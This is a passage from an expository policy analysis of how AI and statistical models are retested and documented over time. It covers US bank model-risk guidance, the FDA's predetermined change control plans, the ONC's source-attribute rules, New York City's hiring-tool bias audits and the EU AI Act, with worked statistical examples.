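The agencies also wanted banks to use several kinds of test, because some check whether a model ranks borrowers correctly and others check whether its forecasts are accurate in absolute terms. This was good advice, given what happened with the models for kidney injury and heart surgery. The bank's model, too, could rank all 10,000 borrowers well and still lead the bank to set aside too little money for losses.

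When a bank adjusts a model, it should test the original and adjusted versions against the same outcomes, which the agencies call parallel outcomes analysis. If the adjusted model had predicted 235 defaults, it would have been off by 25, compared with 60 for the original. If it had done no better than the original, the agencies would have expected further changes, or even a complete redesign, before the bank switched. Like the model card for Perspective's toxicity classifier, this analysis compares two versions on the same test, but it uses real and recent data.

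Back-testing is slow, however. By the time a 12-month forecast has a full score, the bank may be lending to rather different people.

### The yearly review

Unlike datasheets and model cards, the 2011 guidance sets a minimum frequency for review. Banks should review each model at least once a year to determine whether it works as intended and whether the existing validation is sufficient. The review may lead to new tests, but it "could simply affirm previous validation work", so a bank could follow the guidance without testing the model again that year.

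Other parts of the guidance would make it hard for a bank to do only this for long. A bank should validate material changes and carry out ongoing outcomes analysis. It is also good practice for a bank to fully validate every model, with updated documentation, at a fixed interval of its choosing. Still, the yearly deadline applies to the review and not to any of the tests.

Some banks may have missed this distinction. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes a 2025 bulletin in which the OCC told community banks, which are mostly small local lenders, that the guidance did not require annual model validation.

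Under the guidance, new results should reach the people who rely on a model, because validation includes checking that reports based on its output contain suitable indicators of its performance and limits. This answers the fourth question better than most model cards do. But the readers of these reports are a bank's managers and staff, and the guidance doesn't extend the same information to applicants whom the model turns down.

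### The replacement of April 2026

The third main US bank supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments, and advances in modelling.

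The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation but is much more permissive. The agencies now mostly describe what "sound practice involves" or what banks "generally" do, whereas in 2011 they wrote about what banks "should" do.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | Evidence for the model's design, its limits, overrides; full update at each full validation | Design choices, assumptions and development tests; "adequate" documentation |
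| When to check again | Review at least yearly; validation after material changes; full validation at an interval the bank chooses | No fixed interval; timing depends on the model's purpose, method and changes, and on practical limits |
| Who checks | Generally people who neither develop nor use the model | Experts with "sufficient independence"; the rigour of the review counts for more than the organisation chart |
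| Who learns the result | Users and managers, through internal reports | Users "benefit from" understanding the model's limits |
| After persistently bad results | The bank should redevelop the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |

Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the 2026 guidance, so they will not criticise it just for skipping a back-test. They can still act if the bank breaks the law, or if it manages model risk so poorly that its practices are unsafe or unsound.

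The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones that depend on unusually many or complex models. They also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic, such as the calculations in a spreadsheet. (In 2011 they had described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.)

How closely a bank checks a model now depends on the model's materiality, which combines how much business relies on it with what it is used for. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance, and notice if it becomes more material. This is a reasonable use of validators' limited time, but it also lets the bank decide which models to exempt from closer testing, and that judgement may be out of date for the same reasons as the bank's test results.

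The advice on models bought from vendors is probably the most useful part for other industries. Even if a vendor refuses to share its code, data or method, the agencies want the bank to compare the model's output with real outcomes and check that it remains fit for its purpose. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model in much the same way.

### Generative AI and the OCC's guide for examiners

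The 2026 guidance applies to AI that makes numerical predictions, such as a neural network that estimates the risk of default. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies explain that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

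The objection is reasonable, because rapid change is usually a reason to test more often. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly within a year, while a bank might keep the same credit model for much longer. But it is hard to see how the agencies could have extended the existing method without changing it. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted, and there is often no such definite result to compare with a chatbot's answer to a customer. When the agencies published the guidance, they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

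In November, the OCC (2026) then released a separate framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. It is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing and documentation. It uses the term "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, following an executive order from that autumn. The OCC had AI help with the writing, and a human reviewed and approved the text.

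The OCC suggests that controls could depend on the consequences of failure more than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess the risks of each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. It may then also document the system's purpose, permissions and data again. The thresholds for monitoring may depend on how serious the consequences are, how independently the system acts, how much its output varies, and how quickly it changes.

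A rule that requires retesting after material changes works only if the bank learns of those changes. After the unannounced GPT-4o update of April 2025, a bank that had built a customer service tool on that model would have had no reason to retest it until customers noticed a difference. For models that a vendor updates continuously, it is safer to run a small fixed set of tests weekly or daily, whether or not anyone has reported a change.

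Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. If a payment agent makes a disastrous mistake in one of every 10,000 transactions, its accuracy is 99.99%, and a test on 1,000 transactions has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The bank would have to check about 30,000 transactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. An unchanged average therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the agent has become more dangerous.

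Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. An examiner can ask when a bank last tested its chatbot, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have tested it. Internal reports may include significant changes, incidents and the results of checks, so here too the readers are mainly inside the bank.

### NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is meant for AI in any industry. Its "Measure" items cover documentation of test sets and measures, evidence of validity, monitoring in production, feedback, and reviews of whether the measures still fit. Its "Manage" items cover plans for after deployment. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), covers generative AI, which the bank supervisors left out of their guidance.

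Reviewing the measures is valuable because repeating a test doesn't show whether it was the wrong test. OpenAI could have measured users' approval of GPT-4o every day without measuring its sycophancy. The yearly review of bank models has a similar purpose, since it includes checking whether the existing validation is sufficient.

On the four questions, the framework is clearest about what to record, namely the test sets and the measures. It leaves dates and thresholds to the organisation that adopts it. Because the framework is voluntary, it also can't compel anyone to make a new measurement or publish the result. (US federal agencies have separate monitoring rules for their own use of AI, in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.)

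NIST calls the framework a living document and is revising it, so a company that claims to follow it should state which version it means.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including monitoring, technical documentation and logs. Organisations can obtain a certificate, which they keep through surveillance audits and later recertification. The certificate covers the organisation's process, not the results of any one system. Two makers of tuberculosis classifiers could hold the same certificate even if one classifier finds 90% of ill patients and the other finds 60%, so a hospital choosing between them still has to see the test results. The certificate also will not show whether a classifier's sensitivity has fallen at a particular hospital.

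### Should a framework set dates and thresholds?

There is a good case for leaving these choices to the user when one document has to cover every use. A bank may learn within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, but it can take decades to learn whether a mortgage model correctly predicted losses over thirty years. A yearly retest would come much too late for the fraud model, and the bank would learn little from it about the mortgage model. The bank supervisors add that similar models can pose different risks at two banks, so a practice that suits one may be inappropriate for the other.

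Small organisations also have too few cases for a common threshold to work well. A lender with 500 borrowers at 2% risk expects ten defaults a year, but chance alone could easily produce anything from four to sixteen. If every borrower's risk rose by half, the lender would expect fifteen, which is still within that range. A lender required to act on every deviation of five defaults would mostly be reacting to chance.

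Critics can reply that an organisation may conform to such a framework without ever repeating a measurement. This is easiest under the 2026 bank guidance. A bank could class a model as immaterial and decide that practical constraints justify a long wait before the next validation, and supervisors would not criticise it for departing from the rest of the guidance. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would have had to ignore several explicit recommendations, though a reviewer could still complete any given year's review by affirming earlier work.

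The need for flexibility is a strong argument against setting one threshold for everyone, but a much weaker one against requiring each organisation to choose its own threshold and retest date in advance, write them down, and record the new result beside the old one. The lender with 500 borrowers could choose a wide range and a long interval, and explain why. The bank with 260 defaults would have had to decide how much correlation to assume before it knew the count, when it had less reason to choose an assumption that spared it an investigation. The 2026 guidance refers to deviations outside a bank's "established performance thresholds", so the agencies evidently assume that banks have set some.

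## Medical AI and changes approved in advance, 2019 to 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medical device in the United States. A maker of medical AI can agree with the FDA in advance which changes it will make to a product after release and which tests each changed version must pass. Like a bank, the maker proposes its own test thresholds, but once the FDA has accepted them, the maker generally breaks the law by selling a version that misses them.

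### Why the FDA wanted plans for changes

The FDA authorises a device based on evidence about the version the maker submits. If the maker later changes the intended use, or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This works for a hip implant, which may keep the same design for years, but it works badly for machine-learning software, which the maker can improve by retraining whenever new data come in. If every worthwhile update needs another application, a maker may prefer to keep selling a version with known weaknesses.

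In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed a way around this. The maker would submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, and the FDA would review the planned changes together with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that this guidance stayed close to the 2023 draft. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still asks for the same three parts in a plan.

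The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it means only that the FDA recommends something. Makers can also go without a plan and apply separately for each significant change.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the changes. The maker lists each one, gives the reason for it, and specifies how the device should perform afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or the software will make each change, and whether every customer will get the same version.

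The FDA advises makers to limit a plan to a few specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another model of scanner, and adapting a device to a group of patients the maker previously had too little data on. The intended use has to stay the same, so a plan could cover retraining the tuberculosis classifier for diagnosis, but not turning it into a tool that checks whether treated patients have recovered.

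The second part is the protocol, which covers how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance, and release the update. Each planned change needs a specific test with a pass mark fixed in advance. Test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should generally come from several other sites. (AI engineers often use "validation" for the stage at which they choose between trained versions of a model. The FDA calls this tuning, so a good "validation score" in the engineers' sense is not evidence that a device works.)

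In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will keep the device safe. For example, a classifier retrained on images from a new X-ray machine may get worse at reading images from the old one. A maker that recognises this risk will add a test on the old machine's images to its protocol.

### A new X-ray machine, step by step

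Suppose the FDA authorised the tuberculosis classifier for images from one model of X-ray machine, and hospitals have begun to buy a newer one. The classifier maker's plan allows it to retrain the classifier on images from the newer machine, at most once a year, and to send the same new version to every hospital.

For the test, the maker collects X-rays of 400 people with tuberculosis and 400 without it, all taken on the newer machine at three hospitals that supplied no training images. It also collects X-rays from the older machine of another 400 people with the disease. The labels come from laboratory cultures, as they did in the original test. If the maker wants to save time by using radiologists' opinions instead, it should describe and justify the difference in the plan.

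| Test | Condition fixed in advance | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, newer machine | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 85% | 92% (interval 89% to 94%) | Yes |
| Specificity, newer machine | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 85% | 90% (interval 87% to 93%) | Yes |
| Sensitivity, old machine | At most two points below the version the FDA reviewed, on the same images | 87%, compared with 90% | No |

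The first two conditions apply to the lower end of the interval so that a small test can't pass by luck. A measured sensitivity of 88% would fail because the lower end is about 84%. A measured sensitivity of 90% would also fail if the test included only 100 people with the disease, because the lower end would then be about 83%.

The maker can find 400 ill people by picking them from hospitals' records of confirmed cases. But illness may be easier to recognise in these patients than in people screened in a van.

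Under the third condition, the maker compares the new version with the one the FDA reviewed. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, the classifier could lose two points a year and fall from 90% to 80% in five years without failing a test.

The 2022 law includes a similar safeguard for competing products. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version from before those changes. The maker can compare it with the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

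### What happens when a version fails

The maker can't release the version in the table under its plan. It can leave the existing version on sale, because the FDA doesn't treat skipping a planned change as a deviation. It can also retrain the classifier and try again, or submit the failed version in a new application and argue that the gain on newer machines outweighs the loss on older ones.

The maker can't send the new version only to hospitals with newer machines, because it promised in its plan to give every hospital the same version. The FDA does accept plans with different versions for different sites, but a maker has to describe in advance which local conditions would justify them.

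If the maker released the failed version anyway, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which are legal terms for a product that may not be sold. The agency could seize the devices or ask a court to stop the sales.

A maker that keeps testing retrained versions can get one through by luck. A retrained classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, but if the maker tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark with each one.

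The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers set clear limits on what the software may change. Late labels are a particular problem for such software, because a classifier that updated itself every week would have changed several more times before the culture results showed whether the first update had made it better or worse.

### Which results reach users

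The FDA wants users to know that a device has a change control plan and that updates may alter its performance. This belongs in what the agency calls labelling, the instructions and other information supplied with a device. (Labelling in this sense has nothing to do with labels on test examples.)

The FDA recommends that the maker update this information as it carries out changes, with a summary of current performance, a description of the data behind each change, and an explanation of how users will learn about the change, for example through a version history. In the tuberculosis example, a hospital could then read that version 2 accepts images from the newer machine and caught 92% of cases in a test on 400 ill people.

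On paper, this recommendation does more to get new results to readers than anything in the bank guidance or the original model card proposal. A new result would appear in the same place as the old one, where the people who use the device can find it. However, the maker may leave out trade secrets, and the recommendation applies only "when appropriate".

People outside the hospital get less information. The FDA publishes a summary of each authorisation and recommends that it include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a new version must reach. A patient or a rival company could look up the 85% pass mark there. But the summary dates from the authorisation, so it can't include the results of tests the maker ran later.

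Those results mostly stay with the maker. The protocol is partly meant to ensure that the maker still produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, and keeps it in its own quality records. If the maker later applies for another change, it should summarise the earlier ones so that the FDA understands how the device now performs. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate.

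### An unchanged device triggers nothing

A plan requires tests only when the maker changes the device, so it would not require them after the classifier's move to the screening van or the decline of the four unaltered hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study.

The FDA's protocol includes monitoring in real use among the release procedures, but only "as applicable". By law, the agency may require a maker to notify it if a device doesn't function as intended under its plan, so it can ask for more in a particular authorisation. However, the guidance sets no date or size of decline at which every maker must measure performance again.

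Plans may still lead to more reassessment indirectly. A maker that finds a drop in sensitivity on newer machines gains little if the repair needs a new application. With a plan, it can retrain the classifier, run the agreed tests and release the new version. This gives makers more reason to check for drift, but they still decide whether to do so.

### Source attributes for tools inside health records

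Many predictive tools in hospitals are part of electronic health record software and never go through the FDA's device review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which like the FDA is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), tried compulsory disclosure for these tools. The ONC runs a certification programme for record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices.

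In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which revised the certification requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with their certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

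The list resembles that of a model card, and ONC came to call it one. The list would have been useful to hospitals that bought the Epic sepsis model.

HTI-1 had stronger requirements for what developers recorded than for when they tested again. Developers had to disclose their monitoring arrangements, so a hospital could see if these were poor and choose another product. Users could also change the entries, so in principle a hospital could add its own test result to the developer's.

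### The arguments for dropping the duty

In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, the office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish it. ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited a source attribute. It also found no public evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local patients. Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the entries while treating patients.

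It is plausible that clinicians rarely read the entries, but the lack of public evidence shows very little, because what people open in a hospital's record software isn't normally public. The number of views is also a poor measure of value. A purchasing committee might read the entries once, reject a tool, and so protect every patient who would otherwise have been exposed to it.

The office also concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing. When it wrote HTI-1, it had estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. That estimate was probably always optimistic, but the first eleven months were too short to test it, because hospitals don't replace their record software every year and researchers would need time to study the effects.

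The complaint about uneven treatment is harder to answer. The duty applied to developers of certified record software, while other technology companies could sell similar tools without disclosing anything. The developers' trade group called this "simply unacceptable". ONC acknowledged that its legal powers didn't let it treat similar products alike. Extending the duty to every company selling such tools would also have solved the problem, but ONC couldn't do that by itself.

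Developers also described the duty as a burden that held back innovation. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026), ONC estimated that its changes to the certification programme would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. That estimate covers the whole proposal, so it can't be used to judge whether source attributes were worth the work they required. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the office wanted to eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others.

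There was also a political reason. A presidential order of January 2025 required agencies to review rules connected with the previous administration's AI policy. The office said it had first proposed source attributes more than six months before that policy existed, but it considered their aims similar enough for the order to apply.

### The outcome in October 2026

ONC issued the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 proposed. The final rule also removed the AI disclosures. According to Nonalgorithmic, both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks end on December 28, 2026, although a large majority of those who commented on the disclosures wanted to keep them.

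Some of these commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and look after safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value, but replied that the compliance burden discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination.

That reply is weak for tools the FDA doesn't review. Nonalgorithmic considers the rule against discrimination the only remaining federal minimum for those tools, and a sepsis model could miss two thirds of cases in every group of patients without being discriminatory.

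The EHR Association (2026), the trade group that had complained about uneven treatment, welcomed the final rule in general terms. The health department expects the rule as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Developers can keep publishing the same information voluntarily, and some probably will, since they have already done the work for their existing tools. They have less reason to publish it for the next version or to correct outdated entries.

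### What hospitals can check for themselves

Hospitals can still ask for the information when they buy software. Nonalgorithmic suggests that they write the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and require them again with every update to the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small hospital that depends on one supplier for all its records is in a much weaker position.

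Hospital staff can make some checks without new labels. They can compare the hospital's scanners and patients with those in the maker's test, and look up whether an FDA-authorised device has a change control plan and which version the hospital is running. If the classifier's test included only images from the old machine and the hospital has just bought the newer one, the recorded result may not apply.

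A hospital can check an update by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases. Suppose it has saved the X-rays of 100 patients with confirmed tuberculosis. The old version flags 90 of them and the new one flags 82. The new version misses ten patients the old one caught, and catches two the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

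The same results of 90 and 82 would be weaker evidence if they came from two separate groups of 100 patients, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. Testing both versions on the same patients removes the differences between groups. It also takes little extra work, since the cultures are already in the hospital's records. The hospital needs access to both versions before the switch, which is another point to settle in the contract.

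Retesting a system on a saved set of test cases can't show whether the hospital's patients have changed. The hospital needs recent cases with new labels to check that. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% requires 316 ill patients, so ten hospitals could share the work by finding about 32 each. But a large failure at one hospital might not show in the combined figure.

Hospitals should also record how often staff overrule a tool. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to pay for certain treatments, illustrates what such records can reveal. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from reporting on documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights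 group, obtained through a lawsuit.

The 58% is not an error rate, because the software may be meant to pass doubtful requests to a person, in which case many reversals are a sign that the arrangement works. The figures also don't show how many of the software's approvals were wrong. But a hospital that keeps the same kind of log can watch for changes. If doctors dismissed 30% of a tool's alerts last year and dismiss 60% now, someone should find out whether the tool has got worse, the patients have changed, or the doctors have grown tired of it.

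## Laws that require repeated checks, from New York City's bias audits to the EU AI Act

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use the software if its latest audit is more than a year old. The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system but sets no fixed interval for repeat checks. It requires companies to monitor their systems in use and to reassess them after certain changes. Most of these duties start in December 2027 or later.

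### How New York's yearly audit works

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as:

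impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool screens 200 men and 200 women and passes 100 men and 90 women on to an interview, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.90. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool only scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

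US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so if the ratio for women fell to 0.60 at the next audit, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the figure in court.

The impact ratio requires no labels, because the auditor counts whom the tool selected and doesn't have to establish who would have done the job well. This avoids the hardest part of repeating a measurement and makes a yearly deadline practical. It also means the audit doesn't test accuracy, since a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.

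The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. This is stricter than the 2011 bank guidance, which allowed the independent reviewer to be a colleague. The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants. An employer that has used a tool for three years and has enough records can't substitute artificial test data. In principle, every audit after the first therefore reassesses the tool under real conditions.

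The rule sets audit deadlines by date alone, so the next audit is not due any sooner if the vendor retrains the tool the day after the previous audit.

### How an audit can miss bias

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data, which blurs differences between positions and even between employers. A small example shows how much this can hide:

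| Position | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool selects men at twice the rate of women for one job and does the reverse for the other, but the selection rates are equal when the audit pools both jobs.

The impact ratio for scoring tools has a similar weakness. It compares how often each group scores above the median, but few employers interview everyone who does. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

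In a small group, one person's score can also change the ratio substantially. One of the city's examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median, giving the group a ratio of 1.00. If only two had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the employer must still publish the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

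The most common problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much it could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

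selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

In the first example, 90 of 200 women passed. If another 50 applicants didn't give their sex and all were women, the selection rate for women would be between 36% and 56%, depending on how many of them passed, and their impact ratio would be between 0.72 and 1.12. Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for audits that readers may take as evidence that a system is unbiased.

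About one audit report in six used test data. In some cases the applicants' scores came from a random number function, so those audits measured nothing about the tool.

### What employers published, and what the city checked

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on whether employers obeyed New York City's bias audit law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers much as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software.

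The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. An employer needs no audit if it doesn't use such software, or if it decides that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score, and outsiders can't check whether either exemption applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not how many others should have, a problem the paper calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

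Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Companies have an incentive to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

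In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a few low ones can be spread over many audits. But neither collection includes the results of the unpublished audits.

Gerchick and colleagues also looked for repeat audits, which the one-year limit is meant to ensure. They found a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. That is a poor result for a legal deadline, even though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and audits from the last weeks of 2023 weren't yet due for renewal when the search ended.

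Some of the 2024 audit reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. An employer could therefore meet the deadline with old results, much as a bank could complete its yearly review by affirming earlier work. The reports also lacked version numbers, so a reader who saw a ratio change couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool or different people had applied. Employers or auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The rule requires employers to display the latest result until six months after they last use the tool, but it doesn't require them to keep earlier results for comparison.

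According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

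### What the AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include software for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a deployer.

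Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The provisions most relevant to retesting are these:

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date |
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring |
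| Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and declare it in the instructions for use |
| Article 43(4) | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Annex IV is about as thorough as a model card and a datasheet combined. The documentation must cover where the training data came from, how people labelled it, the test data and measures, accuracy for specific groups, and later changes to the system. It must also include test reports with dates and signatures, which the New York reports often lack. Like datasheets, Annex IV has no prompt for providers to record how often labellers agreed with each other.

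Authorities can demand the technical documentation, but the public doesn't see it. The declared accuracy, however, appears in the instructions for use, which go to deployers. For hiring systems, the provider must also upload the instructions to a public EU database and keep the entry up to date, so a rejected applicant could look up the figure.

### A hiring system that its provider retrains

Suppose a provider releases a system in January 2028 that reads job applications and marks each one "interview" or "reject". The provider tested it on 2,000 past applications that recruiters had labelled as qualified or unqualified. The system marked "interview" for 90% of the qualified applicants, with the same rate for women and men, and the provider states the 90% figure in the instructions.

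A year later, the provider retrains the system on newer applications. It has to repeat the conformity assessment only if the retraining is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

A provider does not need a new assessment after yearly retraining if its original documentation described the retraining and the tests each new version must pass, and the new version passes them. The provider adds the test report to the documentation and corrects the declared accuracy if it has changed. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a hiring system approves its own.

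Suppose the provider hadn't planned the retraining, and the new version finds 90% of qualified men but only 78% of qualified women. This very probably affects compliance, so the provider has to assess the system again. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* requires this even if the same customer continues to use the modified system.

An unplanned retraining that doesn't affect compliance is not a substantial modification under the definition. But the provider can't know whether compliance is affected until it tests the new version, so in practice it has to test before it knows whether the law requires a full assessment. Recital 128 suggests a lower bar, treating a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance. A cautious provider would follow the recital, although recitals help to interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves.

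The Act includes a specific exception for systems that keep learning in use. Their automatic adjustments don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, the initial assessment covered them, and the documentation describes them. For a system that engineers retrain by hand, the provider has to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes planned changes of any kind.

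A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment, if it substantially modifies a system, as when an employer alters a hiring tool. The employer may lack the information to carry out that assessment, because the original provider holds the test data and knows the system's weaknesses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, therefore states that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

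### The same system when only the applicants change

Suppose instead that nobody changes the system. Over two years, applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, the applications become more alike, and the system goes from finding 90% of qualified applicants to finding 78%.

This isn't a substantial modification, because the definition covers only changes to the system. The duty to repeat the conformity assessment doesn't arise, however large the decline. Other duties may, but they depend on somebody noticing:

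| Event | New conformity assessment? | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes its tests | No | Update the documentation and, if necessary, the declared accuracy |
| Unplanned retraining that affects compliance | Yes | Update the documentation and the declared accuracy |
| Drift that nobody has noticed | No | Continue monitoring under the provider's own plan |
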